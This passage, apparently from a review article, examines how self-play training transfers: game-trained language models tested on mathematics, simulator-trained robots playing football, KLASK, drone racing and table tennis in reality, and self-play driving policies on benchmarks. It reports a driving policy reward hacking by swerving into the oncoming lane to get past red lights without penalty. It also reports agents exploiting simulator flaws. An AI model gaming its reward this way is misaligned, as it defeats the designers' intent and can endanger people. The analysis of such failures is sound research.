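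### How much was already in the model

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, so apart from the rules and the layout of its network, everything it used to play Go came from its games. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, including a good deal of mathematics, before it plays its first game of tic-tac-toe. Several of the results suggest that the games mostly trained the models to use what they had already learned.

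Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly as high as all three games together. Its three cards allow very few different situations, far too few to teach competition mathematics. The same model gained 9.5 points on graduate-level science questions after playing all three games, though none of them contains any science. (That last comparison is not quite fair, as Liu and colleagues tested the original model on those questions by a different procedure.)

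Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Imitating about 1,000 recordings of play produced almost all of the benefit, and further recordings added nothing. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the moves, the student's average fell to 28.8%, well below its starting level. The benefit evidently came from practice in working through problems in writing.

To look for specific habits that might carry over, Liu and colleagues had another language model label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the answers. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the answers. These counts are consistent with the idea that games strengthen general habits, but they can't establish that the games caused the habits to appear in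 mathematics.

The size of the gain also depended on the starting model. Self-play on the same games improved one Qwen model by 10.5 points and Llama by 2.0. This difference suggests that self-play was not the main source of the ability.

There are also signs that the gains have a ceiling. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) examines a related method without games, in which a language model trains against its own earlier outputs. Scores rose quickly at first and levelled off after the third of six rounds. With games, training on a wider variety may raise the ceiling at least a little. With the number of recordings held constant, Li and colleagues' student averaged 59.1% after imitating four families of games and 63.5% after 23.

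Some transfer did occur, since the models correctly answered questions they had got wrong before, on subjects the games never covered. But a robot policy that starts from random weights lacks the existing knowledge that self-play brought out in these models.

### What stayed the same

Each of these experiments changed the task while keeping a good deal of its surroundings.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
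|---|---|---|
| Sumo agent in wind | A wind replaced the opponent | The body, the ring, and the need to stay upright inside it |
| Hide-and-seek tests | The goal and the reward | The actions, the observations and the types of object |
| Bob's held-out tasks | The goals and some of the objects | The arm, the table, and goals given as exact positions |
| XLand's held-out tasks | The terrain and the game | The program that generates both |
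| Language models on mathematics | The subject | Text as input and output, and answers that a program can check |

Agents achieved the best zero-shot results when training had already covered a wide range of similar cases, as in XLand and with Bob. They mostly had to relearn a skill when the new task required it in a different context, as in shelter construction. This suggests that self-play produces competence across roughly the range of situations designers built into the environment, and that widening this range improves transfer more than playing longer within it.

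None of the physical tasks took an agent out of its simulator, so none could show which skills depended on the simulator's errors. One such skill was the seekers' riding on a box, which worked because the program let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and the box they were gripping moved with them. The trick would have helped in any other task in that simulator, but a real robot standing on a box could not move it this way.

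## What happens when robots trained by self-play compete in the real world?

Several laboratories have trained robots by self-play in a simulator and then had them compete in the real world at football, drone racing and table-top games. The policies normally run on the robots without further training, so the competitions are zero-shot tests of policy transfer. Tricks like riding on a box stop working on real robots, and even ordinary skills such as walking can fail if they depend on details that the simulator gets slightly wrong.

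### Where simulators go wrong

A simulator needs a number for the grip between a foot and the floor, but real grip varies with the material, dust and wear. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), As, Tirumala and colleagues found a fast model race car especially challenging, partly because tyre friction and drifting are hard to simulate.

Motors are another source of error, because a simple simulation assumes that a motor delivers any requested force at once. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built at ETH Zürich to play KLASK, a table-top game in which each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the other's goal. With ideal motors, the robot's peg would reverse direction almost immediately. When the real peg reverses at 0.5 metres a second, it needs 77 milliseconds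 and 2 cm to stop, then 111 milliseconds and 7 cm to get back up to speed.

Information also reaches a robot late. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes small humanoid footballers at Google DeepMind that had 25 milliseconds to choose each movement and often took longer. A ball rolling at 2.8 metres a second, about the speed of a good kick by one of these robots, travels 14 cm in 50 milliseconds. A policy could learn to allow for a constant delay, but real delays vary. The cameras around DeepMind's pitch also lost track of the ball at some angles, and the sensors in the robots' joints drifted out of calibration.

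Contact is hard to simulate because forces change abruptly when a foot hits the ground or a ball, and a small error in timing or position can change everything that follows. Yarden As and colleagues consider simulators more accurate for walking than for tasks that involve a lot of contact or require the robot to interpret camera images of a complicated scene.

### Training on many slightly different floors

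Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training, so that the policy tolerates differences from reality. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new settings from ranges that engineers have chosen. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result over all the draws:

maximise over π: E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from P

Here π is the policy, ξ is one set of physical settings, P describes the ranges, R is the return, and E means the average.

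DeepMind's team varied the floor's coefficient of friction between 0.5 and 1.0. The coefficient is the largest sideways push a foot can make without slipping, divided by the force pressing the foot down. The robots weigh 3.5 kg, or about 34 newtons, so a robot on one foot can push sideways with 34 newtons on the grippiest floor but only 17 on the most slippery one. If a policy learns a fast step that needs 25 newtons, the robot will slip whenever the coefficient is below 0.73, which happens in nearly half of the training episodes. If it falls often enough, training will favour a gentler step that needs less than 17 newtons and works on every floor in the range.

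Training across a range of friction makes the policy cautious. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8, the gentle step leaves more than a third of the available grip unused. If the range had started at 0.1, closer to ice, the safe limit would have been 3.4 newtons, about an eighth of what the real floor allows. In practice, a policy can detect a slip from its recent sensor readings and adjust, so it need not be this cautious. Even so, Haarnoja and colleagues varied only a few things, because too much variation could have made the policy conservative.

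Besides friction, the researchers varied the delay (10 to 50 milliseconds), the errors in the joint angles, and the position and angle of the motion sensor during training. They also attached up to half a kilogram at a random place on the robot's torso and pushed the robot every one to three seconds. Agents trained without these variations and pushes fell over every one or two steps on the real robots and could not score.

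Randomisation does not help much with an error that lies outside the chosen ranges. Ramachandran and colleagues first trained their KLASK player with ideal motors and randomised physics, and it failed immediately on the real machine. The ranges they list cover friction, bounce and the weight of the ball, but varying these does not make a simulated motor respond late. They then recorded less than half an hour of the real motors' movements and trained a small network to predict the peg's next velocity from its last ten commands and velocities. With this network in place of the ideal motors, the policy transferred even without randomisation.

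### DeepMind's small footballers

The DeepMind robots are 51 cm tall, have 20 motorised joints, and play one against one on a 5 by 4 metre pitch. Haarnoja and colleagues first trained two policies separately. One learned to get up from the ground by moving through poses from an existing hand-written routine. The other learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately and stayed down.

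They then trained a new policy to play whole games. At first it mostly copied the get-up skill when it was on the ground and the scoring skill when it was upright. Training maximised

(1 − λ)·Q − λ·D

where Q is the return that the policy can expect and D measures how far its choice of movements differs from the skill's. While Q was below a set threshold, λ rose towards 1 and copying counted for almost everything. Above the threshold, λ fell to 0 and the policy was free to improve on the skill. Its opponents were earlier copies of itself, drawn at random from the first quarter of the saved versions. Drawing from all of them made learning unstable.

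The separate skills were necessary. Agents rewarded only for goals learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. Agents that were also penalised for lying down and given extra rewards for walking towards the ball learned to stand up, but then stayed where they were.

To measure what self-play added, the researchers trained other agents directly against the six opponents they used for evaluation. The self-play agents did slightly better against those six, despite never having trained against them. This is good evidence that a pool of earlier copies provides useful practice, but the comparison took place in simulation.

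On the real robots, the researchers compared the learned policy with the scripted movements available for this model.

| | Scripted, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Turning speed (radians/s) | 0.71 | 2.85 | 3.19 |
| Time to get up (s) | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Ball speed, standing kick (m/s) | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
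| Ball speed with a run-up (m/s) | not tested | 2.77 | not tested |

The gains over the scripts are much larger than the losses from transfer, and the robot walked a little faster in reality than in simulation. But the scripts are easy to beat because they replay fixed movements without reacting to the robot's balance. The gains also come from the whole training procedure, not self-play alone. For example, the robot learned to get up before self-play began.

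In a harder test, the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 in reality. That suggests a loss of about 12 percentage points, though with so few attempts, chance alone could produce that difference.

Some of the tactics transferred to the real robot. When an opponent stood between it and the ball, the robot walked around the opponent in all ten trials and scored in nine. With a clear path, it scored in 13 of 14. In simulation, when the opponent had the ball, the agent first moved between the ball and its own goal in all ten trials. The robot evidently responds to an opponent's position, but the opponent stood still in both tests, so they don't measure how the robot copes with one that fights for the ball.

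### Skild AI's 140 simulated years

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a company post from 23 September, describes a newer football experiment. It started from S1, Skild's large foundation model for robots, which had already trained on human videos, sensor-glove recordings, simulation and remotely controlled robots. S1 then played football in a simulator against recent versions of itself with, according to Skild, "a single objective: score". It could barely walk at first, later learned to stand up after a fall, and eventually dribbled past defenders, shielded the ball and tackled. After 140 years of simulated play, Skild transferred the policy to a humanoid and filmed it in a match.

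The 140 years of simulated play probably took far less real time. For example, 4,000 simulated matches running side by side at real-life speed would add up to 140 years in about 13 days. Skild does not give the number of matches or the computing power it used.

The robot is a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated Self-Play* (2026). The article says S1 first learned dribbling and kicking in separate drills, each with its own reward and a human movement as a reference, and that only the later self-play stage rewarded only goals. Humanoids Daily attributes this to Skild's published account, but the text of Skild's post contains nothing about drills. The post also describes a model that could barely walk in its first simulated months, which is hard to reconcile with a player that had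 already practised dribbling, unless those months include the drills.

The report that S1 was trained with drills is still plausible, because DeepMind's agents could not learn football without a preparatory stage, and a full humanoid moving at random is just as unlikely to score. If the report is right, self-play taught S1 to combine and adapt movements that people had helped to shape, and "a single objective" describes only the last stage of training.

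The footage shows a real humanoid playing football with a person, so the policy does run outside the simulator. How well it plays is much less certain, because companies choose which clips to publish and Skild gives no match scores, success rates or count of falls. Skild also doesn't compare the final policy with the same model before self-play, so outsiders cannot tell how much the 140 years of self-play added.

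Robots can learn to kick well without self-play. *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes another Unitree G1 that learned from human kicking movements and succeeded in 91.3% of its kicks, with the ball in various positions, under different lighting and despite physical disturbances. It performed consistently on indoor and outdoor surfaces. The figure covers kicks rather than matches, but Skild's claim has no measurement of this kind.

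Skild also predicts that physical self-play will take robots far beyond human ability, which it considers the limit for models trained on human data. It says it is extending the method to everyday tasks, but the post contains no results for these.

### One win in ten

The KLASK robot's record is less impressive than the one Skild's videos suggest for football, but it is much better documented. Ramachandran and colleagues trained the robot against a pool of its own past versions, choosing recent ones more often. As in DeepMind's experiment, rewarding only goals was not enough. It produced passive players, so the researchers also rewarded getting near the ball and moving it towards the opponent's goal, and phased out these extra rewards during training.

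On the real board, the policy scored consistently against opponents that stood still or moved at random. It also defended its goal and bounced the ball off the walls. The robot then played ten games of about 31 seconds each against one recreational human player and won one. A single win in ten is compatible with a true win rate from about 2% to 40%, and games against one person are weak evidence of how it would do against human players in general.

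The robot often moved in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 cm, partly because the magnetic link lets the peg lag about 0.4 cm behind the carriage under the board when it changes direction, and partly because of errors in the ball's estimated position. In KLASK, an error of a centimetre was often enough to make a good attack miss, though it would hardly matter to a robot walking across a room.

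### Building against each other

Robots that act together face a further gap between simulation and reality, because their actions take different amounts of time. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), two teams of robot cars raced to build a two-storey structure from blocks and folding ramps, with only enough parts for one team to finish. In the training simulator, all the cars complete their actions at the same moment. A real car takes longer to start from rest than to keep driving, so some cars are ready for their next action before others have finished their last.

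The researchers at Tencent trained the teams in turn. When one team was winning often enough, they froze its policy and trained only the other until it learned to counter it. The cars learned to obstruct the other team by putting a block in its building area, and to steal a block from its structure. Hand-written rules kept them from trying impossible moves and many unhelpful ones.

Zhao and colleagues report "Sim2Real" success rates, but these compare two simulators. They trained policies in a fast, simple simulator and ran them in a slower one with realistic timing. With ordinary training, one team or the other finished its building in 73% of games in the simple simulator and 43% in the realistic one. They then collected situations from the realistic simulator and used them as starting points for more training. They also made 30% of actions fail at random. Together these changes raised the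 realistic simulator's rate from 43% to 67%. Those two rates are each based on 30 games, so some of the improvement may be luck.

The team also ran the policies on physical cars and filmed a car using the blocking tactic. The footage shows that the tactic can work on real hardware, but the published success rates do not measure how often it works there.

### Does competition itself help?

Unlike the experiments above, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, compared a real robot trained by competition with the same robot trained alone. They used 32-gram racing drones and trained two networks of the same design against each other, a method closely related to self-play. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It received small penalties for crashing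 and for sharp turns.

The main control was a drone that trained alone in the same simulator, with the same randomisation. At each step, it earned

r = d(before) − d(now)

where d is its distance in metres from the centre of the next gate. This gives constant feedback but discourages detours. If an obstacle forces the drone to fly a metre away from the gate first, it loses a point before it gains any. Drones trained this way completed 98% and 100% of simulated runs on two open tracks, and none when there were obstacles.

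On an open track, neither policy crashed in simulation. On real drones, the solo-trained policy's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.76 metres a second, compared with 0.43 for the competitively trained policy, which also crashed less. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that an opponent works like extra domain randomisation by creating situations that a drone flying alone would never meet.

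The speed comparison does not isolate the effect of competition, because the two policies differed in their rewards as well as in whether they trained against an opponent. A third policy, trained alone with the simple gate and lap rewards, provides a better test. It completed 98% of simulated runs on the easier track with obstacles, but only the competitive policy completed that track in reality. This suggests that having an opponent helped, although the researchers do not report the number of real-world attempts.

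The real drones showed some tactics too. In one race, the leading drone swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival into the frame. On the harder track, the competitive policy reached 9.9 metres a second against an active opponent but slowed to 8.7 after the opponent crashed, when the policy could no longer lose the points for leading.

Unfamiliar opponents caused problems, as they had for self-trained players in Go and Overcooked. The worst drone in the real races had trained with a mixture of progress and overtaking rewards. It lost to every opponent except the competitive policy, with which it drew all three races because its erratic flying led the competitive drone to crash, twice from a clear lead. Each pair of policies met in only three real races on the easier track, though the competitive policy and the main control also raced three times on the harder one. The win rates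 are therefore rough, but the crashes show that a faster drone could still fail to win.

### A table-tennis robot that learned from real rallies

The best published record against people in these sports belongs to a robot trained without self-play. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes an industrial arm on rails that plays full matches. It won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played before. It beat all the beginners, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, and lost every match against the most advanced players.

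D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained the robot in simulation on balls from real play, because the balls players face in a match are very different from a random selection of all possible balls. They first recorded a small number of rallies between people and trained the robot to return balls with the same starting positions, speeds and spins. The robot then played people, which supplied new balls, including kinds it could not yet return. The researchers added these to the simulator and repeated the cycle.

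Real rallies gave the robot practice with the shots people actually play. Two simulated robots supplying each other with balls would probably have produced mainly shots that suit a robot arm on rails. Any error in the simulated spin would have affected both players equally, so neither would have had a reason to correct for it. Even with real rallies, the robot's skills had gaps where data were scarce. The researchers wanted a special skill for fast balls but could not train one, partly because they had recorded too few such balls and partly because of the hardware.

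The robot's results come from its design as well as its data. It has 17 separate skills and a second program that chooses among them, and it tracks which ones work against the current opponent. But its training did address a weakness of self-play, since a robot that practises only against copies of itself gets a poor idea of how people play.

### What the arenas supplied

Across these experiments, balance and agility transferred best. Blocking and avoiding opponents also transferred, though the evidence is mostly a few trials or film clips. The robots used these skills in places prepared for them, with the same rules, objects and scoring as in training.

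| Robots | How they located the ball or each other | What else the arena provided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's footballers | 14 motion-capture cameras around the pitch | Rubber floor tiles, and ramps that return the ball to the pitch |
| KLASK player | One camera above the board | The standard board, without the magnetic obstacles of the commercial game |
| Tencent's cars | Cameras on the cars that read printed markers | Blocks and ramps of known shapes |
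| Racing drones | 25 motion-capture cameras | Gates and obstacles laid out as in training |
| Table-tennis robot | Two cameras for the ball and 20 for the opponent's paddle | A robot already mounted on rails at its end of the table |

Motion capture removes much of the work of perception. It gave DeepMind's football robots the positions of the ball and the opponent as numbers, and the researchers had only preliminary results with a version that used the robot's own camera.

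The robot footballers also needed regular maintenance, because their performance fell quickly as hip joints came loose and sensors needed recalibrating. Their behaviour changed so much with the battery level that a charge lasted only five to ten minutes of play. Hard kicks and fast steps broke gears in the knees until the researchers added a penalty for high forces there. The researchers also fitted bumpers and replaced the forearms, which had been catching on the robots' own cables. The KLASK machine is sturdier. It played more than 30 games in a row without a hardware failure, and it can reset the ball itself.

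Practice on the real robot could correct some of the simulator's errors, but it can also make a policy worse. As and colleagues studied this in more than 100 training runs with a robot arm, a four-legged robot and the model race car. In their training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much return each action will bring. The critic learned in the simulator, so some of its estimates are too high for the real robot. Training pushes the policy towards those overrated actions, which take the robot into situations where the estimates are even worse, and performance keeps falling. Keeping the simulated data in the training mix and updating the policy less often than the critic prevented this.

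The method still depends on people, who had to put the robot back in position after every attempt. For the race car, an attempt lasted about four seconds.

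## How far has self-play carried in driving?

In some ways, driving is a harder test of self-play than robot football or drone racing, because public roads are not designed for robots and the people using them have not agreed to take part in an experiment. It is still easier than most physical work, because a driver only steers, accelerates and brakes, written rules cover most situations, and a car normally touches nothing but the road. Contact is hard to simulate, but a driving simulator only has to detect a crash, not calculate what happens afterwards. Driving can therefore show how well self-play works in varied places and around other road users, but it reveals little about skills such as handling objects.

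### One policy for all the traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. A single policy controls all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 in each simulated town. Each town uses one of eight maps, which the program also stretches, skews and mirrors. The road users start at random places and try to reach random destinations. Every 0.3 seconds the policy picks one of 12 actions for each road user, such as braking harder while turning further left.

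If every copy drove in the same way, the policy would get practice with only one kind of driver. The researchers therefore gave each road user its own reward, with randomly chosen weights. The penalty for a collision, for example, is

penalty = α + 0.1v

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. Reaching the destination, or a waypoint along the route, earns 1 point. A driver with an α of 3 that crashes at 10 metres a second loses 4 points. A driver with an α of 0 loses only 1, so it breaks even if the crash gets it to one more waypoint.

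Other random weights cover red lights, lane keeping and the smoothness of the ride. The policy receives its own weights as an input, so one network learns many driving styles, and engineers can select a careful one later without retraining. It does not receive the other drivers' weights or destinations. Some of those drivers run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The simulator also occasionally blinds up to 5% of drivers to other vehicles, and it causes up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason.

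In Gigaflow, the policy receives the road layout, the traffic lights, and the position, size, direction and speed of nearby road users as numbers, not camera images. A real car would have to work all this out from its sensors, so Gigaflow tests decisions and largely leaves out perception.

Because the simulator doesn't draw images, a full training run can cover 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which puts the full run at under $8,000. Most of this driving is uneventful, so the training program discards the roughly 80% of recorded moments that turned out almost exactly as the network had predicted. This makes rare situations a larger share of what the policy learns from. Even so, the policy needed 90 million to 1.6 billion km to master many of the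 harder skills, such as merging three streams of traffic at a road closure.

### What the benchmarks measured

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the trained policy on three public driving benchmarks without further training. It beat the best earlier system on each, although engineers had trained those systems on the benchmark's data or designed them for it.

| Benchmark | Test | Best earlier score | Gigaflow |
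|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1–3 km through simulated towns, with staged hazards | 90 | 93 |
| nuPlan | A few seconds of driving that start from a recorded real scene | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | The same, with scenes recorded by Waymo's cars | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

CARLA is the weakest of these tests of transfer, because Gigaflow had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Waymax has no overall score, so the Waymax figures use a combined score that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised.

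The paper's abstract claims that the policy drove "amidst human drivers" in the recorded scenes, which is too strong. The recordings supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths of the other cars. Their speeds came from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a·(1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²)

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safe gap. A car at half its preferred speed with twice the safe gap accelerates at 69% of a. If the gap shrinks to s\*, the car brakes gently. Human drivers also hesitate, misjudge gaps and get distracted by their phones.

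High scores on nuPlan don't require self-play either. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists a planner made entirely of hand-written rules at 92.1. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning without self-play, on about a thousandth of Gigaflow's experience. (*TerraZero* lists CaRL at 90.6, probably for a different version.) Gigaflow's result is good evidence that self-play can produce a policy that drives well on unfamiliar maps, but weak evidence that self-play does this better than other methods.

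The researchers also reviewed the policy's 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and judged that it could have avoided none of them. Of 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, they blamed the policy for five. Many of the others began with a pedestrian already overlapping the policy's car, or involved a car controlled by a formula that swerved into it. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers were judging their own system.

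### Three million kilometres among copies

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also ran 50 copies of the policy together and measured how far each travelled before it hit something or left the road. The average was over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. For comparison, they cite figures for human drivers of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure covers a narrower kind of driving.

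This comparison is weak evidence about safety on real roads, because the test was much easier than the training. The researchers set every copy to drive carefully, removed the random errors in the cars' movements, and used regular traffic lights. They let the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and made it treat vehicles as slightly bigger than they were, as a safety margin. All the drivers were also copies of one another, so the test could not have revealed any private conventions like those of the self-trained cooks in Overcooked. The public benchmarks are better evidence on that point, because other software controlled the rest of the traffic.

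### An attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried Gigaflow's approach at the University of Tartu in Estonia because they want to use a self-trained policy in a real car there. They changed much of the approach and were not trying to match Gigaflow's scores. They trained two networks on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each network had about 600,000 weights, a tenth of Gigaflow's size. One, similar in design to Gigaflow's, practised for 630 simulated years; the other, a transformer, practised for 57.

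On the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93, the first network scored 30 and the transformer 29. A CARLA driving score combines the share of the route that a car completes with penalties for infractions. The first network completed 56% of each route on average, while the transformer completed 84% and so lost most of its points through infractions.

There are too many differences to tell how much of the gap comes from size, practice or the map, and the result does not show that Gigaflow's scores are wrong. The researchers' findings from watching recordings of the failures are more useful.

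| Failure | How common it was | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Drove past a stop sign when no other car required a stop | 62% of 117 stop-sign violations | The reward, which had no penalty for this |
| Used the oncoming lane to get round a red light | 16% of 110 red-light violations | The reward and the way the simulator represents traffic lights |
| Had crossed the line before the light turned red | About 84% of 110 red-light violations | The benchmark, whose definition of a violation differs from the one in training |
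| Hit light poles | Occasional | The benchmark, which gives poles outlines that extend over the road, so the researchers left them out of what the policy observes |
| Stopped halfway round a tight turn | Some of the 17% of CARLA runs in which the car got stuck | Probably the training map, which lacks such turns |
| Hit a vehicle that appeared in front of the car or inside it | 20% of 56 Waymax failures | The benchmark |

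The oncoming-lane trick is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the training simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters a junction, and a car loses points if it touches the line. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swerve into that lane and drive through the red light without a penalty. More practice would not necessarily remove this habit, because it earns reward in the simulator. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising any car that drives through the junction while its light is red. They are puzzled that Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations, since as far as they know its simulator treated traffic lights in much the same way.

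The researchers deliberately set no penalty for failing to stop at stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are far more common in the city, and the researchers didn't want the car to stop at every give-way sign. In CARLA, the policy usually stopped only when traffic made it necessary. In 24% of the stop-sign violations, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and caused a dangerous situation.

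Traffic rules hardly affected who gave way. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which two copies of the policy approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a yield line. The copies never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. The copies had learned some other way to avoid each other, which works as long as both cars use it. A human on the main road would normally keep going, so a self-trained car that pulled out expecting to be let through could cause a crash.

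The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently, and its reward had no term for letting them cross. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it usually stopped or passed behind them, but in 15% of these scenes it drove across in front of them.

Some abilities did transfer from Tartu to CARLA and Waymax. Across three sets of CARLA routes, the transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. This depended on a form of domain randomisation in which the simulator strengthened or weakened each car's steering and acceleration commands by up to 10%, an adjustment hidden from the policy. Policies trained without it steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no real progress.

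### Making self-play more like human driving

A policy trained through self-play won't necessarily drive as people do unless its reward or the other road users require it. Researchers have tried changing both the reward and the other road users.

In TerraZero, by Wu and colleagues at the company Applied Intuition, the self-play cars share the road with scripted cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model or a more elaborate planner, scripted pedestrians who cross at crosswalks or step out between them, parked and crashed vehicles, and roadworks. None of these learn, so the policy being trained can't rely on every other road user behaving as it does. The maps come from real cities as well as from CARLA. The simulator also has an explicit stop-sign rule that requires a car to stay below a set speed for a short time before continuing.

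TerraZero scored 94.2 on the same nuPlan test, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. But Wu and colleagues trained that policy on nuPlan's maps, which Gigaflow had never used, so the higher score does not show that TerraZero's policy transfers better. They also report that their policies learned to drive on the left without explicit instruction. However, the maps given to the policies include each lane's direction, and the reward penalises driving the wrong way, so they only had to follow the lanes and did not need to work out which side of the road a country uses.

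The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Gigaflow scored 0.62 on it, above several models trained on human recordings. Wu and colleagues report that TerraZero outperforms other methods that use no human demonstrations. These results suggest that a good deal of ordinary driving follows from the goals of arriving, avoiding crashes and staying in lane. They are weaker evidence about details such as who gives way, because a car can drive like a human most of the time and still behave oddly at a junction.

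*SPACeR* (2025) adds a score for human-like behaviour to the policy's reward. The score comes from a large separate model that represents driving as a sequence of symbols, much as a language model represents text. The policy can still practise against copies of itself, but a manoeuvre that no person would make lowers its reward. The approach requires a second model during training, and that model is limited by the recordings it was trained on. Wu and colleagues point out that Waymo's public recordings, for example, contain very few cyclists.

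*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses human recordings directly, as an anchor during self-play. In the tests reported below, the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars.

| Maps used for self-play | Human driving used | Driving score | Runs with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0.577 | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 0.661 | 16.8% |
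| 100 | 3 hours | 0.629 | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | None | 0.842 | 5.8% |
| 50,000 | None | 0.893 | 3.8% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data clearly helped when there were only 100 maps. Surprisingly, three hours helped less, and the same was true with ten maps. Going from 100 to 1,000 maps without any human data helped much more. This fits the earlier finding from other simulated tasks that a wider range of situations improves transfer. The figures measure how well the policy drives, not how closely it resembles a human driver.

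### From simple drawings to camera images

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) add the missing camera input in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. Realistic images take too long to render for large-scale self-play, so their simulator, Gigapixel, renders a very simple world in which cars and pedestrians are boxes, lane markings are flat strips and traffic lights are small balls. Even with these simple images, training a large image-processing network by trial and error takes too long, so they split training into three stages.

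In the first stage, a small teacher policy learns by self-play from numerical inputs, as in Gigaflow. It trains for 25 billion steps in scenes taken from nuPlan recordings.

In the second, a larger student network learns to drive from the simple drawings. The student controls every car in the scene. At each point, a copy of the simulator starts from the same scene and lets the teacher drive on for a short time, and the teacher's path becomes the correct answer. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise

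E[L(student's path, teacher's path)]

where L measures the difference between the two paths and E is the average over all the cars in scenes that the student's own driving produced. This last condition matters because a student that only watched good driving would rarely see a car halfway off the road. Here its own mistakes put it there, and the teacher then shows it how to recover. In a comparison with a smaller network, this method reached a given driving score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than self-play from images by trial and error.

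The third stage adapts the student to real photographs. Rowe and colleagues paired recorded camera images with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes. They froze the part of the network that plans the path and retrained only the part that processes images, so that a photograph of a car ahead produces nearly the same internal numbers as a drawing of a box in the same place. The planner can then keep using what it learned in the simulator.

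The experiment tested two versions of the student, one that plans a single path and one that proposes 64 paths and picks the best. The control for each was a network of the same design trained to copy human driving.

| Benchmark and network | Trained to copy people | Trained through self-play |
|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM, single path | 20.7 | 33.2 |
| HUGSIM, 64 paths | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| NAVSIM-v2, single path | 25.5 | 29.5 |
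| NAVSIM-v2, 64 paths | 48.3 | 50.1 |

HUGSIM and NAVSIM-v2 both use images from real roads, but neither tests a car on the road. HUGSIM rebuilds recorded scenes as a realistic simulation, so the view changes as the car moves. NAVSIM-v2 scores the path a network plans from a recorded or slightly shifted position, and the other traffic doesn't respond to it.

The self-play networks did better in all four comparisons, and the advantage was largest for the simpler network. In a stronger control, the human-trained network with 64 paths also trained on simulated examples of recovering from mistakes. It then nearly matched self-play on HUGSIM, with a score of 38.1, and clearly beat it on NAVSIM-v2, with 54.7. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice in recovering from mistakes, whether or not self-play provides that practice.

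Another experiment on HUGSIM supports this. The single-path student scored 33.2 when it controlled all the cars during training and 30.1 when it controlled only one. When it learned by plain copying, without practising on its own mistakes, it scored 18.6. Self-play among students added about three points, while practising on its own mistakes added more than eleven. The three points don't include whatever self-play contributed to the teacher.

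Even the best of these networks completed only about half of its HUGSIM routes on average. On the hardest level, where other cars try to cause collisions, the 64-path self-play network scored 21.6 and the human-trained network scored 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the human-trained network often escaped by driving fast, while the self-play network gave way and got stuck. Over the whole benchmark, the self-play network was moving at an average of 1.95 metres a second when it collided, compared with 5.27 for the human-trained network. A network can therefore score higher on the benchmark by driving in a way that most passengers would not want.

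### What a road trial would add

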